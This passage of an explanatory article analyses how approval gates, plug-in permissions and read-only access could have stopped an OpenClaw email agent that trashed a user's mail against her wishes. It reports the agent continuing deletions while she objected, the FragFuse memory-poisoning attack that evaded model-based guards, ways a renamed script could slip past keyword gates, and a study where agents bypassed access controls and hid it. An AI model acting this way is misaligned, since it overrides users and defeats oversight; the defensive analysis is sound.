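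Whether software can enforce a rule depends on how precise the rule is. Baracaldo calls a rule strict if a program can check it and fuzzy if checking it takes judgment. "Never archive or trash a message before I approve it" is strict, while "Don't delete anything important" is fuzzy, so only a person or a model can apply it. The ConPACT rules include both kinds. File permissions can enforce a ban on opening a confidential folder, but no simple check can enforce a preference for citing primary sources.

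For strict rules, Baracaldo recommends a standard design from computer security. One component intercepts every action, another decides whether to allow it, and a third stores the rules. In an email agent, the first component sits between the model's tool calls and the mailbox. Compaction can't remove the rules because they are stored outside the model's context.

Baracaldo's paper is a survey and reports no experiment on this point. In the inbox experiment, the scripted user never approved a deletion, so a working approval gate would have blocked any deletion the agent attempted, with or without the reminder.

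Some commenters in Tom's Hardware proposed a second OpenClaw to monitor the first. The monitor would have its own context, which wouldn't have to fill up with mail, but a language model would still make its decisions. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse, which breaks a forbidden instruction into pieces and scatters them through an agent's long-term memory. The attack got past all three model-based guards tested against it.

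### Approving terminal commands

OpenClaw had an approval gate for terminal commands a month before the incident. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), from 20 January, compares the gate to a safety interlock, with a command running only if the policy, the list of permitted programs and, optionally, the user all allow it. If a command needed the user's approval but the approval app wasn't available, OpenClaw refused it by default. According to OpenClaw's documentation from later that month, users could choose to be prompted for every command, only for programs not on the list, or never.

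Yue's agent handled her mail through terminal commands, so a prompt before every command would have let her see and refuse the first attempt to trash something. In the screenshots, the commands kept running while she objected. Prompts may have been off, or she may already have permitted the program the agent was using.

The middle setting, which prompts only for unlisted programs, could easily have failed Yue. According to OpenClaw, each prompt offered "Always allow", which ran the command and added its program to the list. The sample list in the documentation identifies a program by its location on disk and doesn't limit what the program may do. If one program both searched and trashed mail, clicking "Always allow" once during a harmless search could have let every later deletion through. Weeks of good suggestions on the toy inbox had given Yue reason to click it.

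Requiring approval for every command avoids this but creates a lot of work. At 25 emails per page, an agent would need 116 approvals to list 2,900 emails, before it suggested deleting any. By then, many users would be approving from habit. Each approval also covers a whole command, however many emails it affects, so a user who approved a loop like the one described in Yue's screenshots would have approved all the deletions in it.

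### Approving individual tool calls

OpenClaw has since added a way to require approval for deleting mail but not for reading it. Version 2026.3.28, released on 29 March according to clawspiral's *OpenClaw v2026.3.28* (2026), lets a plug-in pause any tool call and ask the user, for instance with buttons in Telegram. At the time of the incident, five weeks earlier, a plug-in could only block a call outright, as DEV Community's *OpenClaw v2026.3.28* (2026) points out. Such a plug-in could have protected Yue's mail but could not have asked her for permission.

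The gate blocks the call unless someone explicitly approves it. The reasons to block listed in OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests*, as it stood in November 2026, include a refusal, no reply, and no way to reach the user. The user has two minutes to answer by default and ten at most. This is safe, but an agent clearing an inbox overnight would make no progress.

Approving a fixed batch would reduce the interruptions. OpenClaw records the details of a call when it asks for approval and doesn't let other plug-ins change them afterwards. If a mail tool accepted a list of message IDs, the user could approve 200 deletions at once, and that call could delete only those 200 messages. The approval prompt limits the description to 512 characters, perhaps ten subject lines, so the user would have to review the full list elsewhere first.

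If this gate had covered only a mail tool, it would not have caught Yue's agent, which trashed mail through the terminal. OpenClaw's documentation warns that plug-in approvals don't replace those for terminal commands. A plug-in can also require approval for every terminal command, according to OpenClaw's *Building plugins*, but then the user would again have to approve every search. The plug-in could instead require approval only for commands containing words such as "trash". That would catch the plain commands in Yue's screenshots, but not a script with a harmless name that did the same thing.

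Other settings can weaken or remove these checks. By May, OpenClaw's documentation described an elevated mode, "full", that skips approvals for terminal commands. Despite its name, `openclaw policy` only reports whether a user's settings match written requirements. OpenClaw states that the feature "does not enforce tool calls".

Users can also deny the agent a tool altogether. According to claw-stack, a third-party guide, the agent can't call a denied tool, whatever is in AGENTS.md. Denying the terminal would have stopped the deletions on Yue's Mac mini, but it would also have stopped the agent from reading her mail unless she had given it another way to do so.

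### Limiting what the agent can do to the mail

A mailbox can make deletion reversible, as Gmail does with its trash folder, but this doesn't stop an agent from deleting mail without approval. The owner still has to notice the mistake and pick out the agent's deletions from the rest of the trash before Gmail erases them. Finding wrongly archived messages among years of correctly archived ones could take even longer.

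Read-only access would have suited Yue's request best, because the agent only needed to read her mail to suggest what to delete. Google offers read-only access to Gmail, which lets a program list and read messages but not archive, trash or delete them. After reviewing the suggestions, Yue could have deleted the mail herself or given the agent broader access for that step.

Yue would have needed separate permissions for each account, because the agent was already archiving mail in her other accounts with her approval. With read-only access to the new inbox, its archiving commands would have failed there, even if a summary had merged the two jobs or the agent had treated her earlier permission as still applying. Compaction could not have changed those permissions, and Yue would not have had to approve any commands.

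The drawback is that someone has to carry out the deletions or change the permissions after the review, and a user who does this every day may well leave the broader access in place.

Read-only access also works only if the agent has no other way into the account. An agent with a terminal might find a second saved login on the same machine, or a browser in which the user is already signed in. Some agents look for ways around obstacles. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), which Baracaldo cites, Jha, Triedman and colleagues gave agents simulated errors such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs where agents encountered an error, they went on to do something dangerous, such as exploring systems without authorization or bypassing access controls, and more than half the time they didn't report it to the user. On a machine like Yue's Mac mini, the read-only login would have to be the only one for that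 inbox.
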